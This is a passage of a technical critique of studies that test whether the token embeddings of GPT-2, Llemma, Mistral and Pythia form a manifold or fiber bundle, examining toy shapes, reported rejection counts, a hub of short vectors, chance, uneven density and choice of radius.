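If the horn is cut off at height 1, its rim is a smooth edge, which changes the slope only slightly, like the edge of the flat plate described earlier. The manifold test can therefore barely detect smooth edges, even though its null hypothesis excludes them. This makes rejections easier to interpret, because a single smooth edge near a token is unlikely to cause one.

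If the points are spread evenly over the horn's surface, the number within distance r of the tip grows like r⁵, because the horn's circumference grows like z⁴. For small r, the slope at the tip is then constant at about 5, even though the surface is two-dimensional. A test for changes in slope could therefore miss the singularity at the tip.

Points beside the tip are easier to detect. For a point at a small height h on the horn, the slope is 2 while the ball is smaller than the horn's radius. Once the ball spans the horn's full width, the slope drops to nearly 1, because the horn is nearly one-dimensional at that scale. The slope then rises as the ball reaches wider parts of the horn, to about 1.5 at r = 0.4h and 2.5 at r = h. Such a point violates both null hypotheses, provided enough other points lie nearby.

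Whether they do depends on how the points are sampled. If the horn has height 1 and 1,000 points are spread evenly by area, only about 12 lie in the half nearer the tip, which is too few for a test that starts at the tenth neighbour and needs two full windows. Spreading the points evenly by height would put 500 there, but they would be very dense near the tip, which would change the slopes.

### The lollipop

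A lollipop has a two-dimensional head and a one-dimensional stick, so its dimension changes where they meet. Robinson and colleagues illustrate a similar change by drawing a shape whose fibers are single points in one part and line segments in the other. The volume curves of their two sample points both have corners, but the slope increases in only one curve, so only that point gives grounds for rejecting a fiber bundle.

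The manifold test may flag a point that is not itself singular. For example, a point on the lollipop's stick near the head has a one-dimensional neighbourhood, but the test may flag it because the ball around it reaches the head as its radius grows. Similarly, a flagged token in a language model may be a regular point with an irregularity within the tested radii.

The fiber bundle test can miss the join altogether, depending partly on how the points are divided between the stick and the head. Suppose that the stick has a points per unit length and meets a flat head with b points per unit area at a right angle. For a token on the stick at distance h from the head, the number of points within distance r is

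2ar for r < h,

a(r + h) + πb(r² − h²) for r > h,

as long as the ball reaches neither the free end of the stick nor the rim of the head. The slope is 1 until the ball touches the head. Just past that radius, it becomes 1/2 + πbh/a. If the stick is densely populated or the token is very close to the head, this is less than 1, so the slope first falls. It rises towards 2 only later, as points from the head come to outnumber those from the stick. The manifold test can reject because of the fall, but the fiber bundle test has to detect the rise.

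That rise can be very gradual. For a token exactly at the join, the count is ar + πbr², and the slope rises smoothly from 1 to 2 as r grows. The radius must grow by a factor of 81 for the slope to go from 1.1 to 1.9. Two adjacent windows cover only a small part of this change, and that part may be no larger than the scatter. So the fiber bundle test can miss real changes of dimension even on a simple shape, and a model with few fiber bundle rejections may still have many places where the dimension changes.

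### From two dimensions to hundreds

The ordinary sphere, the horn and the lollipop consist of pieces of dimension 1 or 2, whereas the slopes around GPT-2 tokens are often in the tens or hundreds. Higher dimension alone does not increase the relative noise in the slopes. If points are spread evenly over a flat shape of dimension d, the volumes r^d at which successive neighbours appear follow the same random pattern for every d, so a slope around 50 varies by the same percentage as a slope around 2, and the t statistic is unaffected.

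The range of radii differs between a flat surface and GPT-2's token embeddings. On a flat surface, the radius grows tenfold between the 10th neighbour and the 1,000th, so a ball can start well inside a smooth region and end far beyond it. At the slopes typical of GPT-2, as noted earlier, the radius barely grows over the same range. A junction therefore shows up as a bend between the two windows only if its distance from the token falls within a narrow band. If it is closer, the smallest ball tested includes it, and the test measures only the slopes on the far side. A trial on two joined pieces, for example of dimension 10 and 50, with as many points as a vocabulary has tokens, would show how often the tests find a junction under those conditions and how often they flag points that have none nearby.

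## What the tests reported for GPT-2, Llemma, Mistral and Pythia

In 2024, Robinson and colleagues estimated dimension and curvature around the tokens of GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics. In 2025, Robinson and colleagues added Pythia 6.9B and the formal tests. The results contain two kinds of evidence against a manifold. The dimension estimates cover the whole vocabulary and differ widely between tokens, but they do not come from the formal tests. The tests found that the local slope changes abruptly around a few tokens, about one in a thousand.

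### Dimension and curvature in 2024

Robinson and colleagues found a median dimension of 15.8 for the 1,694 GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit, with the middle half between 10.7 and 22.1. For the other 48,563 tokens, the median was 498, and the middle half lay between 384 and 566. In Llemma and Mistral, the medians for tokens without digits were far lower, at 10.5 and 5.6. These models have only 44 and 31 tokens with digits, too few for a firm comparison.

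The estimator worked well on shapes of known dimension. Its median estimates were between 0.96 and 0.98 for a circle, which has dimension 1, and between 1.90 and 1.97 for a sphere and a disc, which have dimension 2. The study did not test it on any shape with tens or hundreds of dimensions.

The study estimated curvature from the part of each volume curve that the fitted straight line did not explain. The medians for tokens without digits were −63 in GPT-2, −169 in Llemma and −5,036 in Mistral. These figures can't be compared across models because they depend on the scale of the coordinates. Shrinking every GPT-2 embedding ninefold, for example, would change −63 to about −5,100 without changing the shape. In GPT-2, the curvature barely changes the slope of the volume curve. By Gray's formula, a curvature of −63 raises a slope of 498 by only about 0.6 at a radius of 3.8. The estimates are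 also noisy. On a flat disc, where the true curvature is zero, the middle half of the estimates ranged from −65 to 117.

The study concluded that each model's token subspace is a stratified manifold, a space in which manifolds of different dimensions join together. Besides the bends in individual curves, the evidence came from t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points on a flat map, keeping neighbours together where possible. Along one vertical line on GPT-2's map, the estimated dimension changes abruptly within what looks like a single connected region. However, t-SNE can place distant tokens side by side, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge, so the line may cross a gap between two separate groups. Two separate groups of different dimensions would not form a manifold either, but no token would have to sit at a singularity.

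The study's table conflicts with its claim that nearly half of the tokens with digits in Llemma and Mistral are isolated points of dimension 0. The lower quartile of dimension for these tokens in Llemma is 4.92, so no more than about a quarter of them can have dimension 0.

### The 2025 counts

The earlier text of the 2025 paper gives these numbers of tokens with a p-value below 0.001:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold test | Fiber bundle test, small radii | Fiber bundle test, large radii |
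|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 (0.14%) | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 (0.10%) | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 (0.12%) | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 (0.11%) | 0 | 0 |

Across the four models, the manifold test flags 195 of 164,543 tokens, or about one in 840. The fiber bundle tests flag 23, or about one in 7,000. The abstract describes the null hypothesis as "frequently rejected", which overstates these rates. In each model, the share of tokens flagged by the manifold test is close to the 0.1 per cent that a test at the 0.001 level would reject by chance without any correction across tokens.

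Some individual p-values are much smaller than 0.001. The smallest in each model belong to "clojure" in Llemma (4 × 10⁻⁹), "Xan" in GPT-2 (3 × 10⁻⁸), "psychotic" in Pythia (2 × 10⁻⁷) and "CV" in Mistral (2 × 10⁻⁷). Most are not nearly as small. In GPT-2, for example, 57 of the 68 are above 0.0001.

The GPT-2 total may also be slightly too high. "Laughable" and "Thankfully" each appear twice in the list, with different p-values but the same note on whether the token must start a word. Most likely, each token failed the test at both small and large radii, and the list has one entry per rejection rather than per token. That would leave 66 distinct flagged tokens.

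Robinson and colleagues write that fiber bundle rejections are more frequent at large radii, and that this is consistent with flagged tokens having several meanings. Their table has 13 rejections at small radii and 10 at large. Llemma and Mistral together have one at small radii and three at large, as the statement predicts, but GPT-2 has 12 at small radii and seven at large. The counts therefore do not support the explanation.

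### Dimensions at small and large radii

The same analysis produced two dimension estimates for each token. This table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile for each model:

| Model | Latent dimension | Small radii | Large radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
| Llemma 7B | 4096 | 4096, 4096, 4096 | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 4096 | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
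| Pythia 6.9B | 4096 | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

According to the earlier text, these figures cover all tokens, while the conference poster limits them to tokens that pass the manifold test. So few tokens fail that the difference hardly affects the quartiles.

Because a manifold has a single dimension, Robinson and colleagues conclude from the spread that none of the four token subspaces is a manifold as a whole. This argument doesn't rely on a significance test, but it works only if the slopes measure dimension.

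In Llemma, the slopes at small radii clearly do not measure dimension. No shape in a 4096-dimensional space can have more than 4096 dimensions, so three quartiles of exactly 4096 suggest that the software cut off steeper slopes at that value. The 2024 study may show why the slopes were so steep. For each of the two Llemma tokens whose curves it plotted, about 100 tokens were almost equally far away, which made the curve nearly vertical at the start. Robinson and colleagues suspected that rounding of the coordinates caused this, and left out volumes below 100 tokens. That is probably why their median of 10.5 agrees with the 2025 median of 11 at large radii and not with the 4096 at small radii. If the cut-off also applied to the slopes used in the tests, it would help to explain why Llemma has no fiber bundle rejections at small radii, since a slope already at the maximum cannot rise.

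The two columns of quartiles are also hard to reconcile with the manifold counts. In Llemma, at least three quarters of the tokens have a slope of 4096 at small radii, and at least three quarters have a slope of 14 or less at large radii, so at least half of the vocabulary, some 16,000 tokens, must have both. By the same reasoning, the slope falls at least twelvefold for a quarter or more of GPT-2's tokens. Yet the manifold test, which should detect falls as well as rises, flags only 33 tokens in Llemma and 68 in GPT-2, so the counts leave out the largest slope changes in the data. The test may compare slopes only within each range of radii, or the slopes at small radii may vary so widely that even a fall this large is not significant.

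### A cluster of short embeddings

Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, later traced most of the high dimension estimates for GPT-2 to a group of tokens whose embedding vectors are much shorter than the rest and so lie near the origin. In a high-dimensional space, most pairs of vectors are close to perpendicular. Two perpendicular vectors of length 4 are about 5.7 apart, but each is only 4 from the origin, so a typical token is closer to the short vectors than to other typical tokens. Its nearest neighbours are then mostly members of this central cluster, or hub, all at nearly the same distance from the token.

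A ball around such a token takes in much of the hub at once, so the local slope can reach the hundreds even if the token subspace doesn't have hundreds of dimensions.

Quemy tested this explanation by running Robinson and colleagues' released code on a sample of 4,000 tokens before and after removing the 10 per cent of GPT-2's tokens with the shortest vectors. At small radii, the median dimension fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82 per cent to zero. At large radii, the median rose only slightly, from 46 to 57, because distant neighbours rarely belong to the hub.

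Removing the hub lowered the estimates for more than nine in ten of the remaining tokens, so the drop is not simply the result of deleting high-dimensional tokens. The removed tokens also had a median dimension of only 14 under a different estimator, based on each token's 20 nearest neighbours. The longest vectors were the most affected, as expected from the geometry. Before the removal, 54 per cent of the longest quarter had estimates above 300, against 4 per cent of the shortest quarter. Scaling all vectors to the same length, without removing any, lowered the median from 52 to 24, as removing the hub did.

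The hub casts doubt on interpreting GPT-2's small-radius figures as evidence of pieces with hundreds of dimensions, but it doesn't show that the tokens lie on a manifold. The short vectors are part of the embedding table, and in GPT-2 they are mostly frequent tokens, so removing them changes the object under study. A dense centre inside a sparser shell could itself be a departure from a smooth shape with evenly spread points.

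The same mechanism could explain the equidistant neighbours in Llemma, though Quemy did not examine that model. Rounding could produce exact ties, but a hub can produce nearly equal distances without rounding. At a slope of 4096, the radius grows by only 0.11 per cent as the number of neighbours rises from 10 to 1,000.

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 3 of the 4,000 tokens with the hub and 2 without it. The rate in the 2025 paper would give about 5, so 3 is unremarkable for a sample of this size. Quemy does not explain the remaining rejections. There are too few to establish whether the hub affects the test, but the comparison shows that dimension estimates can change more than tenfold while the number of rejections stays about the same.

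The choice of radii also affects the estimates. Quemy used the default ranges in the released code and got a large-radius median of 46, more than three times the 14 in the 2025 paper. The small-radius median was 507, compared with the published 389. Quemy attributes that difference to the sample and the range.

### Estimates by other methods

Two independent studies from 2025 measured the dimension of token embeddings without counting each token's neighbours over a wide range of radii. Lee and colleagues took the 1,200 nearest neighbours of each token and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which points vary most. They defined a token's dimension as the number of directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance.

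In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 with 1,024 coordinates per token, the example values range from 508 for "56" to 635 for the fragment "oit". Random vectors average about 605. These values cannot be compared with the slopes, because a thin curved sheet can bend through many directions and the result depends on the number of neighbours and the variance threshold. Lee and colleagues rely only on the order of the values.

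The order broadly matches the one in GPT-2's slopes. On their poster, Robinson and colleagues label the lowest peak in GPT-2's dimension histogram as numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions. Single English words come next, and the highest peak consists mostly of word fragments. In Lee and colleagues' examples, the numbers "56" and "450" have the lowest values, "police" and "Nissan" are in the middle, and the fragments "acial" and "oit" are near the top. The nearest neighbours of "56" are other two-digit numbers, and those of "Nissan" are other car makers.

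A hub would help to explain this order. A number has many close relatives, which may be nearer to it than the short vectors at the centre, but a fragment such as "oit" has few, so the hub would supply most of its neighbours. The fragment "mathemat" is among the nearest neighbours of "acial", "ussed" and "oit", and "theless" is among those of "But", "conspiring" and "oit". One would expect a hub to produce such repeated neighbours among unrelated words, although Lee and colleagues do not report the lengths of these tokens' vectors.

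Kataiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, instead estimated one dimension for each whole vocabulary. They used the Levina–Bickel estimator, which compares the distance to a token's fifth-nearest neighbour with the distances to the four nearer ones:

m = 4 / [log(r₅/r₁) + log(r₅/r₂) + log(r₅/r₃) + log(r₅/r₄)].

Here r₁ to r₅ are the five distances in increasing order. If the first four are all 1 per cent shorter than the fifth, m is about 100. The harmonic mean of m over all tokens gives the dimension of the vocabulary.

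The estimated dimensions were far below the number of coordinates per token. In the Pythia family, they rose from 25 for the 410-million-parameter model, which has 1,024 coordinates per token, to 122 for the 12-billion-parameter model, which has 5,120. Kataiwa and colleagues suggest that training quickly gathers frequent tokens into a low-dimensional region and leaves rare ones scattered around it. But in seven of the eleven models that Quemy examined in detail, frequent tokens tend to have longer vectors, so rare tokens tend to be nearer the origin.

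Quemy reproduced the Pythia values and found that the growth disappeared with the hub. Without the shortest tenth of the vectors, the six Pythia models had estimates between 9.5 and 17. The study also covered several newer models, with the same estimator:

| Model | Latent dimension | All tokens | Without the shortest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 15 | 13 |
| Gemma-4 | 5376 | 13 | 13 |
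| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7168 | 25 | 14 |
| K3 | 7168 | 63 | 20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5120 | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 5120 | 754 | 74 |

Removing a random tenth of the tokens raised the estimates slightly, so having fewer points did not cause the falls. Gemma-4 has no tail of very short vectors, and its estimate does not change. GPT-2's estimate changes little, even though the estimates for its individual tokens change a lot, because small values dominate a harmonic mean. For example, the harmonic mean of 10 and 500 is about 20.

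These figures extend the dimension estimates to models from 2026, but they are not tests of the manifold or fiber bundle hypothesis. Quemy ran the rejection test only on GPT-2, but also looked for variation within each vocabulary by dividing it into groups of at most 800 tokens. With the hub removed, the typical group had a dimension within about 10 per cent of the value for the whole vocabulary. This is evidence against large regions with very different dimensions. However, on synthetic data the method was accurate only up to about 15 dimensions and gave estimates that were too low beyond that. Averaging over hundreds of tokens would also hide an irregularity around a single token, which is what the tests are designed to find.

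### The flagged tokens

The lists of flagged tokens are mixed. GPT-2's includes ordinary words ("chemist", "playground", "reckless"), names ("Disney", "Vladimir", "Isaiah") and fragments ("uddled", "rodu", "otally"). Llemma's includes programming terms such as "clojure", "grep" and "endl", along with "Heaven", "Charles" and the French word "jeu". Mistral's includes "poured", "allocate", "SEO", four Chinese characters and an unprintable control character. In Pythia, the test flagged "1990", "Hebrew", "radiological" and several strings of punctuation.

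Robinson and colleagues look for grammatical patterns in the lists of flagged tokens, but their summary does not match the tables well. They say that GPT-2's flagged tokens can appear only at the beginning of words, but the table marks only 45 of the 68 that way. They describe Pythia's 54 as nearly all fragments or short sequences with little meaning of their own, but about half are complete English words or names, including "psychotic", "collector", "chairman" and "Austria".

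Even an accurate description of the lists would need a comparison with the rest of the vocabulary. If two thirds of all GPT-2 tokens began a word, a random selection would produce about 45 out of 68. The paper does not give the share of tokens that begin a word for any of the models.

The Mistral token "ember" has a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and is the paper's main visual example. A figure shows its neighbourhood projected from 4096 dimensions to three. The authors point to apparent cusps at "ember" and "P", and to apparent pinch points, like the links between sausages in a chain, at ":" and "ly". Of these four, only "ember" is among Mistral's 40 flagged tokens. The other three pass the test at the 0.001 level, although they look just as irregular in the figure.

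A projection can create such features even when the original shape is smooth. For example, the curve (t, t², t³) is smooth, but dropping its first coordinate leaves (t², t³), which has a cusp at t = 0. Going from 4096 dimensions to three discards far more information, so we can use the picture to choose places to examine but not to confirm a singularity.

### Do flagged tokens have several meanings?

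Robinson and colleagues favour the linguistic explanation that singularities may arise where a token has several meanings, which Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius had proposed for word embeddings in 2020. Robinson and colleagues apply this idea mainly to tokens that fail a fiber bundle test. "Affect" (GPT-2), "wins" (GPT-2) and "monitor" (Mistral) can each be a noun or a verb, and "wins" can also be the start of "winsome". The fragment "aunder" (GPT-2) can form "launder", which can mean washing clothes or, in a criminal sense, laundering money.

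The idea is plausible because training gives each token a single position for all its uses. A token with two unrelated uses might end up between two groups of neighbours, and the groups could have different dimensions.

But the examples are weak evidence, because the authors chose them after seeing the results and did not compare them with tokens that pass. Many common English words can be both noun and verb, and the criterion for fragments is even looser, since almost any short fragment can form an ambiguous word with the right prefix or suffix. The same fiber bundle lists also contain "laughable", "nuance", "donor" and "Thankfully", each of which has one main meaning. "Set", "run" and "bank", which are standard examples of ambiguous English words, are absent from all four models' lists. Their absence further weakens the evidence from the examples, but it does not refute the explanation,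 because a test can miss a real irregularity.

A fair check would match each flagged token with several unflagged ones of similar length and frequency, then count the dictionary meanings of both. The counting should be blind, so that nobody looks harder for a second meaning of a flagged token. With only 23 fiber bundle rejections, many of them word fragments, the comparison could detect only a large difference. The 195 manifold rejections would give it more power.

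The explanation also predicts some agreement between models, since "monitor" is as ambiguous in GPT-2 as in Mistral. Among the flagged tokens that appear as readable text in the tables, only "assumes" is shared by two models, GPT-2 and Mistral. If the tests had picked tokens at random, the six pairs of models would share about 0.3 tokens on average even with identical vocabularies, so one shared token is not surprising. The lack of agreement could mean that each model's training creates its own irregularities, as the authors propose. It is equally compatible with false rejections, and with real irregularities that the tests detect only occasionally.

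### Whether Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary

The authors' case for the influence of training depends mainly on comparing Llemma and Mistral. They say the two models have identical token sets, so any differences in which tokens are flagged must come from the embeddings rather than the vocabularies. Both papers give a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens for each model.

In their 2024 study, Robinson and colleagues mark a token as numeric if it contains any digit, and they count 44 such tokens in Llemma and 31 in Mistral. Identical vocabularies would contain the same number, so either one of the counts is wrong or the vocabularies differ, despite their equal size.

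If the vocabularies differ, the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Some tokens flagged in one model may not exist in the other, and tokens that both models contain may have different neighbours because other entries are missing. Comparing only shared tokens would be sounder, provided that the tests also ignored unshared tokens when counting neighbours. A better experiment would compare two training runs of the same model with the same vocabulary but different random starting values. A token flagged in both runs would suggest an effect of the language or the training data, while lists that overlapped no more than expected by chance would suggest accidents of training or of the test.

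## Chance, uneven density and choice of radius as explanations for the rejections

In each of the four models, the manifold test flagged only slightly more than the one token in a thousand expected by chance at its 0.001 level. Chance might therefore account for most of the flagged tokens, unless the p-values already include a correction for vocabulary size. A real bend in a volume curve can also have causes other than a singularity, such as tokens spread unevenly over a smooth shape or a ball whose radius exceeds the shape's reach.

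### How many rejections chance would produce

The table compares the p-values in the earlier text with the numbers expected by chance if every token were regular and had a single uncorrected test. The chance figures, in brackets, are not from the paper. Each is the vocabulary size times the width of the p-value range, except in the last column, where it is half the total because a constant slope is equally likely to appear to rise or fall.

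| Model | All flagged | p from 0.0005 to 0.001 | p below 0.0001 | Rising slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 (50) | 24 (25) | 11 (5) | 19 (25) |
| Llemma 7B | 33 (32) | 5 (16) | 15 (3) | 1 (16) |
| Mistral 7B | 40 (32) | 16 (16) | 10 (3) | 3 (16) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54 (50) | 21 (25) | 12 (5) | 0 (25) |

If the p-values are uncorrected, chance predicts the totals well, giving 165 rejections across the four models compared with the 195 reported. But it predicts too few very small p-values. The lists have 48 below 0.0001, where chance would give about 16, and seven below one in a million, where it would give about 0.2. So even if the p-values are uncorrected, either some tokens are irregular or the test produces extreme p-values more often than it should.

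Few tokens would still be significant after correcting for the number tested. Multiplying the smallest p-value in each model by its vocabulary size gives about 0.0014 for "Xan" in GPT-2, 0.00014 for "clojure" in Llemma, and 0.008 for both "CV" in Mistral and "psychotic" in Pythia. Only "clojure" stays below 0.001. At the more common 0.05 level, seven tokens would be significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a milder correction that allows up to 5 per cent of rejections to be false on average, would keep 15, including "ember" in Mistral.

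Robinson and colleagues say that the smallest p-values in their summary table account for multiple testing. These are the smallest values in the token lists, rounded up, so Robinson and colleagues did not correct them further for the summary. If the listed values include a correction for the whole vocabulary, chance explains almost none of the 195, and it is a coincidence that all four totals are close to 0.1 per cent.

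The statement could be true and the chance figures could still apply if the authors corrected only for the windows at each token. GPT-2 could then have up to about 50 false rejections.

Quemy's rerun on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens supports this reading, though only weakly because there were so few rejections. It flagged 3 tokens, and chance would give 4. If the correction covered all tokens, it would be less severe for this sample than for the full vocabulary, so the flagged share should have risen, but it did not. A better check would be to run the code on half of the tokens while still measuring their distances to the whole vocabulary. The small p-values will roughly halve if the correction covers all tokens and stay the same if it covers only the windows at each token.

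The last column of the table is hard to explain by chance alone. The manifold lists include every fiber bundle rejection, so the fiber bundle counts show how many of the flagged slopes rose. If the test erred equally in both directions, there would be about 82 rises across the four models, but there are 23. GPT-2's 19 rises are not far from the expected 25, but Pythia has 54 rejections and no rises, which such a test could not plausibly produce. Something makes falls more likely than rises in at least three of the models. The match between the totals and the chance figures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the same calculation predicts the wrong split between rises and falls.

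The match also depends on each token being tested only once, but the duplicate entries in GPT-2's list suggest two tests per token, one at small radii and one at large. Two tests would double the number of rejections expected by chance to about 100 for GPT-2 and Pythia and 64 for Llemma and Mistral, well above the reported totals. The tests' false-positive rate would then have to be lower than the stated level.

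Repeating the analysis on a related model would help separate chance from real structure. Lee and colleagues found that the local geometry of a token is similar across language models, so a real irregularity in GPT-2 should often reappear in GPT-2 medium, which has the same vocabulary. If the test flagged 68 tokens at random in each model, the two sets would share about 0.1 tokens on average. Even three shared tokens would be unlikely to occur by chance, although they could still reflect uneven density rather than singularities.

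### Whether the t-test's assumptions hold

All of this assumes that the individual p-values are valid, but the slopes are not independent and include extreme values. The size of the problem depends on how many rows go into each slope, and it is easy to calculate for the three-row slopes in the worked example.

Suppose tokens lie evenly over a flat d-dimensional shape. The slope at a row is then approximately 2d/G, where G is the sum of two independent exponential random gaps, each with mean 1. G is usually near 2, which gives a slope near d. But when three neighbours happen to lie at almost the same distance, G is close to zero and the slope is very large. Nearly 2 per cent of rows have a slope above 10d. The average slope is 2d instead of d, and the variance is infinite.

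Such outliers mostly prevent rejections rather than cause false ones. If one slope in a window of W has a huge value x and the others are negligible, the difference between the two window means and its standard error are both x/W, so t is about 1 however large x is. An outlier can therefore hide a real change in dimension.

The overlap between slopes has the opposite effect. Neighbouring slopes share one of their two gaps, so when one is high, the next tends to be high too. The slopes have no finite variance, but their reciprocals do, and the correlation between neighbouring reciprocals is 0.5. For a t-test on the reciprocals with windows of 20, the overlap makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4. A t of 3.6, which should occur by chance once in a thousand tests, would occur more than once in a hundred.

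It is unclear which effect is stronger for the slopes themselves, and the answer may differ between moderate and extreme p-values. Holm's correction is valid under any dependence between windows, but only if each p-value is accurate far out in the tail. Checking a p-value as small as that of "clojure" by simulation would take more than 200 million trials on regular data, so that p-value depends almost entirely on the t-test's formula.

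The tests for different tokens are also not independent, because nearby tokens share many neighbours. If they were independent, the number of false rejections would have a standard deviation of about 7. Dependence doesn't change the average of 50, but false rejections may come in clusters, so the total can vary more.

### Uneven density

A test can also reject correctly for a reason that has nothing to do with singularities. Consider a token on a long straight line with one other token per unit of length, except for a stretch on one side, between distances 1 and 2, where the density is 10. (The units are arbitrary, and multiplying all the densities by 1,000 would not change the slopes.) The number of tokens within distance r is

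2r for r up to 1,

2 + 11(r − 1) for r from 1 to 2,

13 + 2(r − 2) for r above 2.

The local slope is 1 until the ball reaches the dense stretch, then jumps to 5.5. It falls to 1.7 by the far end of the stretch, drops to 0.3 just beyond it, and climbs slowly back towards 1. The line has dimension 1 everywhere, no singularity and infinite reach. But the local slope changes sharply and rises twice, which violates both null hypotheses.

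A general formula explains the jump. When a ball grows slightly, the tokens it gains depend on the density at its surface, while the number it already holds depends on the average density inside. On a flat shape with no edge nearby, the local slope is

d × (average density at the surface) / (average density inside).

Just past r = 1, the surface of the ball consists of two points, with densities 10 and 1. Their average is 5.5, and the density inside is 1. By the same formula, a single slope cannot identify a dimension. The slope of 53 around "#" could come from points spread evenly in 53 dimensions, or from points in 10 dimensions that are 5.3 times as dense on the ball's surface as inside it.

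A steady increase in density from one side of the token to the other has no effect, because the denser side of the ball makes up for the sparser one. What matters for small balls is whether the token sits at a peak or in a dip. If the density f varies smoothly, the slope is approximately

d + r² Δf / ((d + 2) f),

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of the density in d perpendicular directions. This has the same form as Gray's correction for curvature. A flat shape with uneven density produces the same first correction as an evenly covered shape with scalar curvature −3Δf/f, so neighbour counts at small radii cannot tell the two apart.

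Such smooth variation is often too gentle to cause a rejection. For example, with 50,257 points drawn from a ten-dimensional normal distribution and neighbours counted from its centre, the slope falls from about 9.1 at the tenth neighbour to 7.6 at the thousandth, a small drop compared with the scatter. Clusters with sharp edges are a more likely cause of false rejections.

The effect of uneven density depends on the contrast. If the densest part of a flat shape is κ times as dense as the sparsest, the formula keeps the slope between d/κ and κd. A slope that changes by more than a factor of κ², or more than fourfold for a twofold contrast, would therefore be evidence against the shape itself. The earlier text lists p-values but not the slopes before and after each change, so readers can't apply this check to the flagged tokens. Uneven density also has less effect on a slope measured over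 a wide range of neighbours. Between the 10th and 1,000th neighbours, a twofold contrast can raise the overall slope by at most 18 per cent, although a tenfold contrast can double it.

The manifold hypothesis would be impossible to refute without a limit on the contrast in density, just as it would be without a lower bound on reach. A smooth density on the plane can be concentrated so close to a lollipop that a sample from it would look just like a sample from the lollipop, even though the plane is a manifold with infinite reach.

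Other work on manifolds states such limits explicitly. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) compares two theorems about reconstructing a manifold from samples. The theorem by Genovese and colleagues assumes that the points underlying the noisy sample are uniformly distributed over the manifold. The theorem by Fefferman and colleagues allows uneven sampling but requires the density to stay between a fixed minimum and maximum, and its guarantee is weaker when the minimum is lower.

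Robinson and colleagues describe their null hypothesis in the conference abstract as "a relatively flat and smooth structure" around each token, with no condition on density. Their Theorem 1 allows tokens to be unevenly distributed, but it covers only balls below a size that depends on both the reach and how quickly the density changes. The procedure limits the radius using only an estimate of the reach.

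There is good evidence that token embeddings are unevenly spread. In GPT-2, the hub of short vectors differs greatly in density from the rest of the embeddings. Token frequency seems to contribute to the unevenness, although the tokens nearest the origin are mostly frequent ones in GPT-2 and tend to be rare ones in most of the models that Quemy examined in detail. Rare tokens may lie near the origin because training changes a token's input embedding mainly when the token occurs in the text, so a token that hardly ever occurs can stay close to its small random starting values. The clusters of related words that Lee and colleagues found around tokens of low dimension also make the density uneven.

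None of this shows that density caused the rejections in the 2025 paper. In Quemy's rerun, removing the hub, the largest known difference in density, barely changed the number of rejections. Smaller clusters could still have caused them. Comparing flagged tokens with unflagged ones of similar frequency and vector length would be an easy way to look for an effect of these clusters.

### Choice of radius and the reach defence

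Robinson and colleagues argue that their rejections would still matter even if the radii they tested were too large. If a slope changes at a radius below their estimate of the reach and the shape is smooth, its true reach must be smaller than they estimated, so any manifold that fits the data well must be highly curved. They expect a model to behave unstably near a token where the test rejects, whether the cause is a singularity or high curvature.

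This is a reasonable reply to the question of whether the flagged tokens are truly singular, since a finite sample cannot always distinguish a singularity from a very sharp bend. But for the same reason, the tests cannot support the stronger claim, made in an online *Literature Review* of the paper, that the token space is "riddled with singularities".

The defence is also incomplete, because a reach below the estimate need not be small. If the analysts estimated a reach of 4.0 and the true value was 3.9, the shape would bend almost as gently as they had assumed. The earlier text does not give the estimate for any model, so readers cannot tell from a rejection how sharp the bend would have to be.

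Estimating the reach by eye from volume curves is also unreliable, since the method has no known error rate. Formal estimators have problems too. Koulakis and Seibold point out that the reach is a minimum over pairs of points, so a few bad pairs can determine the answer, and their own estimates had isolated spikes for some families of images. They also quote rates of convergence from Aamari and colleagues for when the directions along the shape are already known. With n points on a d-dimensional shape, the error in the inverse of the reach shrinks like n^(−1/d) when two parts of the shape nearly touch. When sharp bending limits the reach, the guaranteed rate is only n^(−2/(3d−1)). Ignoring constants, 50,257 points on a ten-dimensional shape reduce the error to 34 per cent of its value at n = 1 in the first case and 47 per cent in the second.

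The effect of a wrong estimate on the tests depends on the dimension. Take two parallel, flat, two-dimensional sheets a distance h apart, joined smoothly far away like the sides of a folded blanket. The reach is at most h/2. For a token on one sheet, the slope is 2 until the ball touches the other sheet at r = h, where it jumps to 4. A test that included radii this large would reject both hypotheses even though the shape is smooth. With ten-dimensional sheets, the slope would rise only from 10 to about 10.6, because the ball takes in the second sheet very gradually.

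Ordinary curvature also has little effect on the slope over the narrow range of distances in a vocabulary. On a 100-dimensional sphere with a radius of 5, the slope falls only from about 86 to 82 between distances of 3.6 and 4.0, the range in the GPT-2 plots, even though these distances are close to the full reach. In high dimensions, then, choosing a radius that is somewhat too large is unlikely to produce an abrupt bend by itself. A very thin shape can produce one, since the slope drops when the ball becomes wider than the fibers, but a thin tube has a small reach, and the paper's defence covers that case.

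The direction of the slope changes fits this explanation. If the fiber bundle test works as its results suggest, the slope fell at 172 of the 195 flagged entries. Thin fibers, edges and spherical curvature all make slopes fall, and every volume curve must eventually flatten because the growing ball ends up containing every token. Most of the rejections are therefore compatible with the fiber bundle hypothesis, even if all of them reflect real structure.

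Choosing the range of radii after looking at the data may also have affected the number of rejections. The tests will reject too rarely if the range stops before the visible bends and too often if it includes them. The earlier text does not report how the counts change with the range. Repeating the tests with several ranges and listing the tokens flagged in all of them would show how much the results depend on this choice.

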